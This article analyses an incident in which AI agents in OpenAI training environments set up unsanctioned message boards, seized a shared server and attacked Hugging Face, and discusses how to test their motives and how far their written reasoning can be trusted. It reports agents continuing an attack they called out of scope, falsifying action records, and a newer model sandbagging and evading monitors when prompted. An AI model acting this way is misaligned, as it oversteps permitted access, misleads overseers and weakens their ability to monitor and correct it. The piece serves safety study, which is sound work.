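| It learns that any correct flag will pass | Submits the flag at once | Keeps looking for the intended solution | Delays submitting to look around |
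| The task is solvable but hard, and the scorer's code is easy to reach | Reads the code to find a shortcut | Solves the task | Reads the code even if it offers no shortcut |
| Unfamiliar files offer no help with the task or the score | Ignores them once it knows this | Ignores them once it knows this | Opens them anyway |

Real agents may have a mixture of aims, so the experiment would need many runs and should measure how much of its budget each agent spends on useless information. An agent may also join a search simply because others are already searching, so the experiment should include agents that can't contact others.

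Wijk and colleagues could not run such tests on the main model involved because they had no access to it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers didn't either. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. METR had raised that question in an earlier post on what a full investigation should ask. According to The Decoder, METR asked there whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. If copies of the model from different stages of training still exist, OpenAI could give each of them the useless files. If the habit appeared only after training on tasks that rewarded snooping, that would support the third explanation.

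### Predicting a repeat without knowing the motive

OpenAI could have foreseen some of this without knowing why the agents did it. Its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. On 26 June, agents took control of the same kind of shared server and again left messages for one another. Their heavy use caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI then switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the messages, and allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. New agents started running that evening and were communicating within about 20 hours.

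Erasing the messages left in place the conditions that had led to the behaviour: tasks that agents couldn't complete, a server they could all reach, and enough time to look around. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. These signs made another unsanctioned board likely, but they gave much less reason to expect an attack on Hugging Face, because that attack depended on a false belief about the scorer and on what a few agents happened to find.

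Designers could also change these conditions without knowing the agents' motive. They could remove the impossible tasks, give agents an accepted way to report that a task can't be done, and prevent agents in separate tests from writing to anything they share. Each change would remove either a reason to search or a way to do it.

### How far to trust written reasoning

The agents' reasoning showed that those that already had the flag kept working because of a belief about the scorer. A log of the attack would not have revealed this, because it would only show agents copying private datasets, which looks like a search for answers. The reasoning also showed that the agents recognised what they were doing. One wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same, so it should continue.

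Some evidence suggests this reasoning was candid. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents planning to manipulate their written reasoning to fool the scorer, and found none. One agent considered falsifying its record because it assumed its thoughts might not be logged. The reasoning was in one respect more trustworthy than the record of the agents' actions, which was falsified in about 7% of the transcripts, though all of these falsifications appeared to be small tests.

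Candid reasoning can still be incomplete. Many agents joined the attack without much thought about whether it would help with their own task. They may have mentioned the scorer because everyone on the board was discussing it, but joined because they tended to do whatever the group was doing. Probes in *Sokoban* raised the same problem, since a network can represent a fact that doesn't affect its moves. Researchers could test for this in a similar way, by taking a transcript from just before an agent joined, replacing its belief about the scorer with the truth, and letting the agent continue. If it joined just as often, the belief was probably not the cause.

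Reading a model's reasoning may also become less informative as models change. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, says the company plans to monitor written reasoning more. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

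Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of control over its own reasoning, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI documentation quoted by Gizmodo, merely telling the model about a monitor can make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Short reasoning is hard to interpret because the model may have had little to work out or may have left something out.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flags depend partly on what a model writes in its reasoning, a model that reveals less would also be flagged less often.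 OpenAI could check this by comparing only the two models' actions, such as which files they opened and which systems they contacted.

If agents like Astra carried out a similar attack, investigators might find far fewer than 97 in 100 writing about the scorer, even if just as many were looking for it. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning. Probes of a model's internal activity are one possibility, but researchers would need to train them on cases where they already knew the model's aim. The sealed simulations could supply such cases, because the useless files and the truthful description of the scorer would let researchers infer an agent's aim from its actions.
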